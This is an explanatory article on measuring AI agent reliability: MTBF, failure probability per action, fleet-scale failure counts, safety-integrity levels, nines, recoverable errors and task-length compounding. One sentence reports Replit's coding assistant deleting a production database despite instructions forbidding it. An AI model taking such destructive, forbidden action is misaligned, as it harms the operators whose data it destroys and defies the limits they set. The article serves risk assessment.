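# Mean time between failures and probability of failure per action as measures of risk in deployed AI systems

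## Failures per hour and failures per action: the basic measures

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average time a system operates between failures. Probability of failure per action is the chance that a given action will be a failure. Engineers have used both kinds of measure for machinery, electronics and software for decades. The same measures now apply to driverless cars, chatbots and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by calling other software, browsing the web or changing files. An operator needs such a measure to decide whether to let a system run and how closely to supervise it. But different figures for the same system can all be correct and still support opposite decisions. For example, an operator might accept a one-in-a-million chance of failure per action but not the roughly one thousand failures a day that would result if a fleet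 of copies together took a billion actions daily.

The time-based measures come from hardware engineering. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, report that a 1965 US Navy handbook gave every monolithic integrated circuit, whatever its design, the same constant rate of 0.4 failures per million hours. The standard test is to run a system for a while and divide the operating time by the number of failures. Reliability engineer Roltsch (2024) says government and industry have relied on this "classical MTBF test" for fifty years. Software engineers also began with a simple measure, counting defects, and developed their theory later. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, place AI agents at that early stage now.

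### What counts as a failure, and over how much use

A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its users or its specification require, under a definition fixed in advance. The definition in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes "operation of a functional unit in any way other than as required", a clause that *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces and discusses. A program that keeps running but gives a wrong answer has therefore failed, just as one that crashes has.

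People can disagree about what "as required" means even for a device as simple as a disk drive. Schroeder and Gibson, in *Disk failures in the real world*, studied replacement records for about 100,000 drives and found no single definition of a faulty one. Customers run their own tests, with their own thresholds, and often replace a drive as a precaution. One vendor reported finding nothing wrong with 43% of the disks that customers returned. If the vendor counts only the other 57% as failures, its failure rate is little more than half the customers' rate. *Reliability Metrics* (National Research Council, 2015) describes how the US Department of Defense deals with this problem by keeping several counts, so one vehicle can have quite different mean times between operational mission failures, between critical failures and between system aborts.

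A failure also differs from a fault, which is a flaw in a design or program that produces failures when triggered. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Repairing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A program with many known faults can therefore be much more reliable than one with few.

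Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures, and without it a count is not a rate. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that exposure for AI systems may be miles, task-hours or tool calls (requests that an agent makes to other software). They show the difference between a count and a rate with 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which test cars from four companies in California dropped out of autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by raw count gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. Most public knowledge of AI failures consists of counts without exposure, or of single stories. When Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, people reading the news could learn that such a failure was possible, but not whether it happens once in a thousand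 sessions or once in a hundred million.

A failure figure is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of the failure, the exposure, and the conditions of use. The most important of these conditions is the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation or request occurs in real use. The National Research Council writes that for any system "there is no such thing as a single true mean time between failures".

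Reliability also differs from safety. Reliability is the ability to keep delivering the required service under stated conditions, and safety is freedom from intolerable harm. An agent can be unreliable but safe if its frequent mistakes are harmless. An agent that almost always succeeds may still be unsafe if one of its rare failures deletes a company's records.

### Three measures from one log

Suppose a company runs an agent for 500 hours. In that time the agent makes 40,000 tool calls, and reviewers judge 20 of them to be failures. If each tool call counts as one action, these figures are enough to calculate all three basic measures.

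| Measure | How to estimate it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures (MTBF) | operating time ÷ failures | 500 ÷ 20 = 25 hours |
| Failure rate (λ) | failures ÷ operating time | 20 ÷ 500 = 0.04 per hour |
| Probability of failure per action (p) | failures ÷ actions | 20 ÷ 40,000 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 |

These are estimates, and another 500 hours of operation would give somewhat different ones. Operating time is the total across all copies under test, so ten copies running for 50 hours each count as 500 hours, the same as one copy running for about three weeks. If the failure rate λ is constant, it equals one divided by the MTBF. Converting λ to p also requires the action rate r, which is 80 calls an hour in this example.

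Strictly, MTBF applies only to items that someone repairs and returns to use, according to *mean operating time between failures* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the official online vocabulary of electrical engineering. For items that are discarded after one failure, the term is mean time to failure (MTTF), the expected operating time up to that failure. The two are equal when the failure rate is constant and each repair leaves the item "as good as new", a condition given in Electropedia's *mean operating time to failure* (2015). Restarting an AI agent in a fresh session may well restore it fully. If it carries over its memory and half-edited files from the failed session, it may start in a worse state than before. If the developer responds by retraining the model, the result is better treated as a new item, whose failure record starts from zero.

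Measures per use also predate the AI era. Some equipment wears more from switching operations than from time, and for such equipment Electropedia defines *cycle-related mean operating time between failures* (2002) as the expected number of cycles between one failure and the next. The inverse of p is the same kind of quantity, and for the agent in the example it is an average of 2,000 tool calls per failure.

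### The chance of getting through without a failure

An average is seldom what an operator wants. The practical question is how likely the system is to get through a shift, or a job, with nothing going wrong. For a period of t hours the chance of no failure is

exp(−λt)

and for n actions it is

(1 − p)^n.

Each action succeeds with probability 1 − p, and the per-action formula multiplies these probabilities to get the chance that all n actions succeed. The hourly formula applies the same reasoning to time. Dividing the t hours into a large number m of short slices gives each slice a failure chance of about λt/m. The chance of surviving every slice is then (1 − λt/m)^m, which approaches exp(−λt) as the slices get shorter.

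In an eight-hour shift, the example agent makes 640 calls. The hourly formula gives a probability of no failures of exp(−0.04 × 8), or 0.73, and the per-action formula gives 0.9995^640, also 0.73. The results agree because both failure rates come from the same log and the agent works at a steady pace.

Both formulas assume that the failure rate is constant, so that the thousandth hour or action is as risky as the first, and that failures are independent, so that one does not make the next more or less likely. The exponential model is the only one with a constant failure rate, according to NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook. Engineers like it because it needs a single parameter and because many components spend most of their lives with a steady failure rate, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. But Schroeder and Gibson found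 that neither assumption held for disks, a textbook application of the model. Replacement rates rose with age from early on, and replacements were correlated in time. There is even less reason to expect independence when an agent's early mistake stays in its working memory for the rest of a task.

### MTBF is not a lifespan

An agent with an MTBF of 25 hours has about a 37% chance of running for 25 hours without a failure, because λt equals 1 when t equals the MTBF, and exp(−1) is about 0.37. Many people misread the MTBF as a promise of about 25 hours of trouble-free running. Half of such systems fail within 0.69 of the MTBF, which for the agent is a little over 17 hours. The mean is well above this median because a minority of long runs pull it up.

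A disk with a rated MTBF of 300,000 hours has about a 2.9% chance of failing within a year, calculated as 1 − exp(−8,766/300,000), where 8,766 is the number of hours in a year. Because 300,000 hours is about 34 years, a buyer might wrongly conclude that the disk will last that long. A manufacturer could arrive at this rating by running 1,000 disks for 3,000 hours each and seeing ten failures, which is three million disk-hours, or an average of 300,000 hours per failure. None of those disks would have run for much more than four months, so the test provides no evidence about what happens to a disk in its tenth year, let alone its thirtieth.

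Large operators therefore tend to quote the yearly percentage, which is harder to misunderstand. Backblaze (2026), a cloud storage company, reported an annual failure rate of 1.36% for 2025 across more than 344,000 drives. That rate is equivalent to a mean time of about 73 years, which is longer than modern hard disks have existed.

A failure rate can be wrong in either format. The datasheets for the drives that Schroeder and Gibson studied listed an MTTF of 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 hours, which means at most 0.88% should fail per year. Customers commonly replaced 2 to 4% a year, and 13% on some systems, so a buyer who relied on the datasheet would have stocked far too few spares. Part of the gap comes from customers' looser definition of failure, and part probably comes from heat, workload and age.

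### Systems that wait and systems that run

Why keep two families of measure, if one log can supply both? The reason lies in how a failure leads to harm.

A chemical plant's emergency shutdown system may sit idle for years. If one of its valves sticks, the defect can stay hidden until the plant overheats and needs the valve. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that for a system like this, the engineer wants the probability that it is in a failed state when a demand arrives. A demand is an occasion when something calls on the system to act. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* lists fly-by-wire control, which moves an aircraft's control surfaces electronically, among the continuous systems. It works throughout the flight, and a dangerous failure can cause an accident at once, without a separate demand, so the relevant measure is how often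 it fails per hour.

IEC 61508 uses both measures in its targets. It sets bands of permitted failure probability per demand for systems that seldom act and bands of permitted failure frequency per hour for the rest, and suggests one demand a year as the dividing line. Some systems need both measures. The National Research Council gives the example of a cruise missile. Testers can strap missiles to aircraft, fly them for long periods and compute a mean time between failures for the flight, but launch, target recognition and detonation each happen once, so testers need the proportion of successes for those.

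"Failure on demand" can mean that a system is unable to respond or that it responds wrongly, and the difference is important for software. The standard's average figure measures unavailability, which is roughly the share of time that the device is unable to respond. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* applies this measure to a program that resets itself between demands. The program is always available, so its unavailability is zero, yet it may give the wrong response to one demand in fifty. For AI, the probability p is the chance of a wrong response. The same chapter argues that a fixed program can have a failure probability even if it fails on the same inputs every time, because those inputs arrive unpredictably. Language models add another source of chance, since the same prompt can produce different outputs.

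### Where an AI agent falls

An AI agent waits for a task, as the shutdown system does, and then may work for minutes or hours, each step depending on the last, as a flight control system does. Unlike the missile, it has no clear boundary between the two phases, because it alternates between deciding and acting throughout.

This makes every unit of exposure awkward. An hour spent waiting for a slow website counts the same as an hour of issuing commands. Action counts vary too. On GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended questions that agents answer by searching the web, Rabanser and colleagues found that the number of steps an agent took varied noticeably between repeated attempts at the same question. Whole tasks seem a better unit, but the assessor has to define where each one begins and ends. In Zhao's example of a billing dispute, the assessor must decide what resets between conversations, whether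 handing the customer to a human is a success, and how to count customers who give up. Reasonable people will make these choices differently. For example, Pan and colleagues would credit an agent that notices its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person, but a company that bought the agent to reduce its call-centre costs might count the same event as a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues go further and argue that the classical definition of reliability does not yet apply to agents, because none of its three requirements is met. What counts as a failure is ambiguous. For example, a booking agent may change the right flight for the right customer but skip the identity check. The range of demands is open-ended, since an agent on the web can meet any page or instruction. The operating conditions shift as software, data and users change. Until the field settles these matters, the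 researchers propose measuring narrower things, such as whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.

Zhao, by contrast, holds that the old concepts still apply and only the modelling gets harder. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different products. A general-purpose agent with free access to the internet is about as hard to specify as Rabanser and colleagues fear. A customer-support service that reads account summaries and answers billing questions, but cannot change the accounts, is easier to specify, and Zhao writes out a complete acceptance rule for it. For a named group of customers and a named version of the software, the service is accepted only if the test results show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a serious failure. The 2.5% is only illustrative, but the rule specifies the failure,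 the exposure and the conditions.

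## Converting between time and actions, and what happens at scale

Zhao's acceptance rule allows serious failures in fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations. A company that handles 40 such disputes a week could meet the rule and still see nearly one serious failure a week, while one that handles 40,000 with the same software could see nearly a thousand. To predict the number of failures, an operator has to multiply the probability of failure per conversation by the number of conversations.

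### From failures per action to failures per hour

If one copy of a system takes r actions an hour, and each action fails with probability p, the expected number of failures in an hour is p added up r times. The failure rate is therefore

λ = r × p

and the mean time between failures is

MTBF = 1/(r × p).

For a fleet of N copies, the expected number of failures per hour is

N × r × p.

For the agent in the earlier log, multiplying 80 calls per hour by 0.0005 failures per call gives 0.04 failures per hour, which matches the rate taken directly from the log.

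These averages hold even when failures cluster, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. The chance of a failure-free period, however, depends on whether failures are independent. The per-action and hourly formulas for that chance agree almost exactly when p is small but differ when p is large. At a p of one in ten, the true chance of ten actions without a failure is 35%, while the hourly, exponential formula gives 37%.

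Suppose an agent fails on one action in a million and takes 100 actions an hour. Its failure rate is 0.0001 per hour and its MTBF is 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months of continuous running. A customer who runs one copy for a three-month project will probably never see it fail.

The developer has 100,000 copies running at once. Together they take ten million actions an hour and fail ten times an hour, which is 240 times a day and about 88,000 times a year. One copy has a 99.99% chance of getting through an hour without a failure. If failures are independent, the whole fleet has a failure-free hour about once every two and a half years. With the same p, the customer may reasonably leave the agent unattended, while the developer needs people on duty day and night.

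### Faster agents and idle copies

If a new version of the agent works ten times faster with p unchanged, each copy takes 1,000 actions an hour. Its MTBF falls to 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and the fleet fails 100 times an hour. A buyer who compares only MTBFs will conclude that the new version is ten times less reliable, while one who compares only p will see no change and may not expect the tenfold rise in failures.

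The developer could bring the MTBF back to 10,000 hours by making the agent pause after each action. That would not improve the agent's decisions, so a system can have a long MTBF just because it acts slowly. But the pause could be useful if a person is supervising the agent, because they would have 36 seconds to check each action at 100 actions an hour and only 3.6 seconds at 1,000. If p counts only the failures that supervisors miss, it will probably rise when the agent speeds up.

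Copies in a real fleet also act at different rates. Suppose that of the 100,000 original copies, 20,000 take 400 actions an hour, 40,000 take 50 an hour and 40,000 sit idle. The fleet still takes ten million actions an hour and still fails ten times an hour. But a busy copy has an MTBF of 2,500 hours, a slow copy has one of 20,000 hours, and an idle copy takes no actions that could fail. Dividing the fleet's 100,000 copy-hours by its ten failures gives an MTBF of 10,000 hours, which does not describe any of the copies. Leaving out the idle copies gives 6,000 hours. A published MTBF for an AI agent is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer explains whether waiting time counts. Multiplying the fleet's total actions by p is a safer way to estimate failures, because it requires no assumption about what a typical copy does.

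### Failures per unit of work

Neither an hour nor an action is a fair basis for comparing an agent with a person. Suppose an insurance clerk decides five claims an hour, an agent decides 50, and each gets one in 1,000 wrong. The clerk makes a mistake every 200 hours on average and the agent every 20, so the agent looks ten times worse per hour. Over 100,000 claims, however, each makes about 100 mistakes, though the clerk takes 20,000 hours and the agent 2,000.

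Failures per action would not settle the comparison either, because an agent and a clerk divide the same claim into different steps. The better denominator is a unit of finished work, such as a claim decided, a parcel delivered or a patient's scan read. *Beyond pass@1*, a 2026 paper on the reliability of AI agents, comes closer to this by replacing time with task duration when it adapts MTBF and failure rates to agents. It counts a task as a failure if the agent does not complete it or completes it in a degraded form. If "duration" means the time a person would need, working faster does not worsen an agent's score.

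If the agent and the clerks have the same error rate per claim, total harm rises only if more work gets done. That can easily happen, because people tend to have more work done when it is cheaper. The insurer might use the agent to review small claims that it used to pay without checking, and so decide 300,000 claims a year instead of 100,000. The agent would then make about 300 mistakes a year. Even with half the clerks' error rate, it would make 150, more than the clerks made. Whether this is bad depends on what the extra reviews are worth, which no failure measure includes.

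The right denominator depends on the decision. An insurer deciding whether an agent can replace its clerks should compare the two on failures per claim. An insurer or regulator concerned with total harm over a year needs the failures per claim, the number of claims that year and the average harm per failure.

To staff a response team, a manager needs to know the fleet's failures per hour. If the fleet of 100,000 copies fails ten times an hour and each failure takes one person half an hour to fix, five people will be busy on average. After the tenfold speed-up, 50 will be. The team also needs some slack, because failures do not arrive evenly. With an average of ten an hour, about one hour in twenty will have 16 or more, even if the failures are independent. If they share causes, the worst hours will have more failures than that average suggests.

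### The same conversion in a safety standard

The targets in IEC 61508 rest on the same conversion. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest, and gives each level two sets of limits. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces them from the current edition:

| Level | Functions that seldom act: fewer dangerous failures than | Functions that act often or continuously: fewer dangerous failures than |
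|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 1 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 100 million hours |

Each level is a band that extends down to a tenth of its limit, so level 4 runs from 10^-5 to 10^-4 failures per demand and from 10^-9 to 10^-8 per hour. The hourly limits are the per-demand limits divided by 10,000. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) traces this factor to the length of a year, which the standard takes to be roughly 10,000 hours. The two columns therefore match for a function that faces one demand every 10,000 hours. At level 4, for example, multiplying 10^-4 failures per demand by 10^-4 demands per hour gives the hourly limit of 10^-8 failures. A year actually has 8,760 hours (Analog Devices, *Hardware Reliability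 Metrics*), so at one demand a year the columns differ by about 14%, which is small compared with the factor of ten that each band spans.

One demand a year is also the boundary between low-demand and high-demand mode. In both modes, a function acts only when called on, while in continuous mode it keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. The hourly limits apply to high-demand and continuous mode. A device can run constantly and still be in low-demand mode, as in Intertek's example of a household smoke alarm, whose sensor is always working although a fire may never happen.

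Engineers multiply in the same way to predict accidents. In *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) describes a safety function that fails on one demand in 200. With one demand a year, that gives one hazardous event in 200 years. *Concepts and Requirements*, course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), gives an example that needs both kinds of measure. A fire pump has a 2% chance of not starting. Once running, it fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour, and a fire lasts three hours on average, which adds another 3%. The pump therefore fails in about 5% of fires. With one fire every 20 years, a fire burns unchecked about once in 400 years. The same calculation would suit an AI agent that can misread a task at the start or go wrong during the hours it spends on it.

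If the acceptable number of failures per year is fixed, p has to fall as use rises. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, calculate this for a system that releases gas from a process plant to a flare. The safety function may fail on 0.5% of demands if there are two a year, 0.2% if there are five, 0.1% if there are ten, and 0.05% if there are twenty. The last limit moves the function from level 2 to level 3. All four limits allow 0.01 failures a year, so a limit in failures per hour would have stayed the same. For functions like this one, which act on demand but fairly often, the process industry's version of the standard permits either measure and gives no guidance on choosing between them.

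Someone who used the wrong column could also badly misjudge an AI agent. The agent in the example fails once in a million actions. If each action counted as a demand, that would be a hundred times better than level 4 requires. But the agent acts 100 times an hour, so the hourly column applies, and its rate of 10^-4 failures per hour is ten times too high even for level 1. The standard counts only dangerous failures, however. If one in a hundred of the agent's failures were dangerous, it would have 10^-6 dangerous failures per hour, which is within level 1.

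Meeting the numerical limit is also not enough to qualify a system for a level. Redmill writes that nobody can show by testing that software meets the hourly limits, and that the levels mainly determine how rigorous its development must be. The strictest level is hard to reach even for conventional equipment. According to Lundteigen, some industries exclude it as unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

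### When multiplication gives the wrong answer

Multiplying the demand rate by the failure probability can overstate the number of accidents if a single hidden fault causes all the failures. Analog Devices gives the example of a device that develops a dangerous hidden fault about once in ten million hours, or 1,100 years, and that nobody tests during its 20-year life. A fault that appears at a random moment in those 20 years stays in place for ten years on average, so the average probability that the device is out of action is about 0.9%. With one demand a year, multiplication gives about one accident in 110 years, ten times the rate at which the device breaks. But if someone repairs the device after each accident, accidents cannot be more frequent than breakdowns, however often demands come. The multiplication goes wrong because it assumes the fault stays hidden for ten years, when the yearly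 demand would expose it within about a year.

For an AI agent, p is usually the chance of a wrong response, which can happen separately on each action, so r × p is a sound estimate of the failure rate. The exception is an agent that gets stuck. If its password expires, every database call will fail until someone notices. A log might then show 600 failures with a single cause, and the number would depend mostly on how quickly a person stepped in. An assessor should count all 600 when measuring how many customers received no answer, but only one when predicting repair work.

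### Nines of reliability

Very small values of p are awkward to write and compare, so engineers often count nines instead. A system that succeeds on 99% of its actions has two nines of reliability, and one that succeeds on 99.9% has three. AI Safety Book's *Nines of Reliability*, a page that accompanies Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, also gives a formula that works for values in between. In terms of the failure probability p, the number of nines is

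k = −log10(p).

The average number of actions per failure is 1/p, which equals 10^k. Each extra nine divides p by ten and multiplies this average by ten. The following table applies this to the agent that takes 100 actions an hour.

| Nines | Failure probability per action | Actions per failure | MTBF of one copy | Failures per hour in a fleet of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 hour | 100,000 |
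| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 hours | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 10,000 hours | 10 |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 1 million hours | 0.1 |

Improvements of one percentage point can differ greatly when measured in nines or in actions per failure. In the textbook's worked answers, going from 62% to 63% adds 0.012 nines, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.301, about 25 times as much. The first change raises the average number of actions per failure from 2.6 to 2.7, and the second raises it from 50 to 100.

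Nines also make it easy to calculate how much more reliable each action must be as deployment grows. Going from one copy to 100,000 multiplies the failures by 10^5, so the developer would need five more nines to keep the fleet's total as low as that of a single copy. Making every copy ten times faster requires one more. An agent with six nines would therefore need twelve, or one failure in a trillion actions. A developer is unlikely to achieve this by improving the model alone, and would more plausibly accept some failures and work on catching them or limiting their damage.

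Cloud companies also use "nines" for availability, the share of time that a service is running. A table from Harvey Mudd College converts three nines of availability into 8.8 hours of downtime a year, and four nines into 52 minutes. A chatbot could be online 99.99% of the time and still answer one question in ten wrongly. MTBF can cause the same confusion between uptime and accuracy. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies failure rates and MTBF to an AI service, using system status data from platforms such as OpenAI. Status data record whether a service is working, so an MTBF based on them may help a customer plan for outages, but it does not show how often the answers are wrong.

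### How large real fleets are

OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief from December 2026. Most of these people are not using it at any given moment, so the number of users is a poor substitute for N, and the number of messages is more useful. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* gives more than 2.5 billion messages a day as the latest figure OpenAI has disclosed, but that is probably out of date. According to an OpenAI paper cited by the software vendor Panto, 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If 1.2 billion people now write at the same pace, they send about 4.4 billion messages a day.

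Suppose one reply in a million contains a serious failure. ChatGPT would then produce between 2,500 and 4,400 such failures a day, or one every 20 to 35 seconds. But an average user, who sends 26 messages a week, would see one about every 750 years, so hardly any user could learn from personal experience that the problem exists. One in a million is surely too optimistic for ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date. At one in a thousand, the average user would see a mistake about every nine months, and ChatGPT would make millions a day.

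These totals can grow quickly without any change in the model. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months, a rise of 20%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which draws on a 0.1% sample of accounts, found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If both changes applied to the whole user base, failures would rise by 80% with p unchanged.

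One user can run several agents at once, so there can be more copies at work than users. Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office tasks, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). More than 60% of them ran several tasks at once at some point in the day, up from less than half in mid-April. A fleet of 100,000 copies running around the clock is realistic, since five million people would produce the same number of agent-hours if each ran one agent for about 3.4 hours a week.

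Counting messages also misses most of what agents do, because one request can set off hundreds of tool calls. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users* reports that agentic work through Codex accounts for 99.8% of the tokens generated each week within OpenAI. For such a company, a failure probability per message would lead to a very different forecast from one per tool call, even with the same number of users. Zhao lists tasks, conversations, responses, tokens and hours as possible units for a language-model service, and the value of r depends on which one the assessor picks.

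## What counts as an action, and how errors add up over a task

The failure probability p and the action rate both depend on the choice of unit, and some activities, such as driving, do not divide into obvious units. Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, estimated the reliability of human drivers to explain why driverless cars were progressing so much more slowly than language processing and image generation. She argued that researchers grade models on average performance, whereas a driverless car has to match human drivers in the rare moments when a mistake could kill someone.

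The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles. Vance assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, so one decision in ten billion is fatal. That is ten nines of reliability, though the percentage in her post, 99.999999999%, has one nine too many. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reached about 99.997% reliability with its text-generation models. Vance concluded that human drivers were around five orders of magnitude more reliable than a very good deep-learning model.

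The 100 decisions per mile are a guess, and the result scales with the guess:

| Assumed decisions per mile | Implied chance that a decision is fatal | Nines | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 8 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 12 | 1 |

The failure probability changes by four orders of magnitude while the number of deaths stays the same. Redwood's models could be 3,000 times or 30 million times as likely as the drivers to fail on a given action. No observation could settle which row is right, because nobody can say whether holding the wheel steady for a mile is one decision or thousands.

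Vance likewise assigned pilots 100 chances to crash per flight and surgeons 200 chances to kill the patient per operation. Her figure for shooting is firmer because rounds of ammunition are sold and counted. Americans buy about ten billion rounds a year and about 500 people die in gun accidents, which gives one accidental death per 20 million rounds. For AI agents, tool calls appear in a log but "decisions" do not, so a second assessor could check a figure per tool call.

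Even the shooting figure depends on what counts as a failure. A commenter, gwern, pointed out that it leaves out suicides and homicides. Vance replied that intentional killing is less like error than like misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goal. An assessor could reasonably include or exclude these deaths.

### Errors that get corrected

The strongest objection to Vance's estimate came from another commenter, ArthurB. He wrote that drivers make many more than 100 decisions per mile, not 100 life-or-death ones, and can easily correct most of their mistakes with another decision. For example, a driver who follows too closely can notice and slow down. This is a recoverable error, one that someone can still notice and correct before it causes harm.

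The objection can be written as a formula:

harm per action = e × u

Here e is the chance that an action is an error, and u is the chance that nothing catches the error in time. The death rate on the roads reflects e × u. Vance says top models score about 99.9% on MNIST, a handwriting test. That score reflects e alone, because a model gets one attempt at each digit and nobody corrects it. Vance therefore compared the models' errors with the drivers' uncorrected errors. Ivan Vendrov made much the same complaint in the comments and added that people avoid catastrophe largely by acting cautiously when they see something they do not understand.

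Aviation shows how large the difference can be. The commenter avturchin recalled reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes, but gave no source, so the number is only illustrative. Vance cites 40 million commercial flights and a handful of fatal crashes a year. If flights last two hours on average and pilots cause four of the crashes, pilots make 800 million errors a year and one in 200 million of them ends in a fatal crash. On these numbers e is large, at ten errors an hour, and almost all of the safety comes from u.

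The person who made the error is not the only one who can lower u. The commenter dsj credited institutions, which add safeguards so that no outcome depends on one person avoiding mistakes. RedMan credited the engineers who spent a century designing roads and vehicles that make crashes easier to avoid and less damaging. Design can also improve one term while worsening the other. According to romeostevensit, drivers in tests steered more precisely with joysticks than with steering wheels but crashed more, because it was easier to make an extreme movement by accident.

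Another commenter, JBlack, thought it doesn't matter that some of the reliability comes from the surroundings. If people are reliable only with their training and procedures, and an AI system cannot use these, then people are still the more reliable choice for the job. That is right for a decision about replacing people, but it also means that nobody can assume the human value of u for an AI system. As dadadarren observed, everyday jobs have evolved around the mistakes that people tend to make, so a checking procedure that finds nearly all of a clerk's typing errors may miss a well-written paragraph about a contract that does not exist.

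Suppose a company is choosing between two agents that edit customer records. Agent A makes one error per 1,000 edits and writes directly to the live database, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors. Agent B makes one error per 200 edits, but it holds each edit for an hour while a program checks it against other records. The program catches 98% of the errors.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
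| Errors in 100,000 edits | 100 | 500 |
| Share that nothing catches | 40% | 2% |
| Harmful errors in 100,000 edits | 40 | 10 |

Agent B makes five times as many errors but does a quarter of the harm. It also requires 490 corrections instead of 60, and customers wait an hour for a change of address to take effect. The company should prefer B if corrections cost it little and wrong records cost it a lot. A benchmark that reports only errors per edit would rank the agents in the opposite order.

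The value of u is harder to measure than e, because the assessor may also miss errors that nothing else caught. It can also change when the agent does not, for example when reviewers get busier or edits arrive faster. The assessor also has to decide whether a corrected error counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues treat a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning. That rule is sensible for a developer looking for weaknesses, but an operator counting harm would leave such cases out.

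The parts of Vance's argument that still hold do not depend on the number of decisions per mile. A model with 99.9% accuracy on a benchmark may be nowhere near good enough for work in which an uncorrected error can kill. The benchmark may also be too small to measure the accuracy required. The MNIST test set has only 10,000 images, a handful of them ambiguous, so nobody can use it to verify 99.9999% accuracy. A driverless car also has to match the human death rate per mile, whether by making few errors, recovering well from them, or both. ArthurB would hold it to the stricter standard of a rested and attentive driver, because the average includes drunk and tired ones. Douglas_Knight answered that the average driver is the right comparison if robots replace all drivers, but that if they replace taxi drivers first, the right comparison is the average taxi driver, who is probably sober. Crash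 rates measured per mile now allow such comparisons without any assumption about decisions.

Vendrov also suggested a simple way to lower u: let the model decline to answer. He guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines on handwritten digits if they output "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2%. Ash Gray doubted that this would carry over to more complicated tasks without a lot of engineering for each one. Someone also has to handle the cases the model declines, which would be two million a day at 0.2% of a billion daily actions.

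### Per message, per user or in total

Chatbots have natural units, such as the message and the user, but the choice of unit still affects how serious a problem looks. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these estimates amount to one message in 2,000, one user in 670 each week, and 1.2 million people a week. Readers might think the problem negligible if they saw only the first of these figures, or think that ChatGPT attracts people in crisis if they saw only the last. At the same rate, today's 1.2 billion weekly users would include 1.8 million such people.

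Simple multiplication does not convert between the per-message and per-user figures. The average user sent about 26 messages a week in mid-2025. If the 0.05% of messages had been spread evenly over users, about 1.3% of users would have sent one each week, which is nearly nine times the reported share. Most of the gap probably arises because people in distress send many such messages. Some of it arises because the definition used for messages is broader.

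Calculating a figure per user per year would also require knowing how much the group overlaps from week to week. If the same people appear every week, the yearly share is also 0.15%. If each week's group is an independent draw from all users, the yearly share is about 7.5%.

None of these figures is a failure rate, because a message from someone who may be planning suicide is a demand, and a failure occurs only if ChatGPT responds badly, for instance by encouraging the person or missing the signs. With 800 million users sending 26 messages each a week, about ten million messages would call for a careful reply. If ChatGPT handled one in 100 of those badly, 100,000 messages a week would get a bad reply, but the failure probability over all messages would be only one in 200,000. An assessor interested in this kind of failure should therefore divide the number of failures by the number of messages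 that call for a careful reply, and report the number of those messages separately.

### From steps to whole tasks

An agent's user usually cares less about single actions than about whether the agent finishes the task. If every one of a task's n steps has to succeed, the chance of finishing is the earlier (1 − p)^n, again assuming that failures are independent. It falls quickly as tasks get longer:

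| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will fail most 100-step tasks. To finish 99% of them, it needs to get 99.99% of its steps right. Each tenfold cut in the error rate per step allows tasks about ten times as long at the same rate of success.

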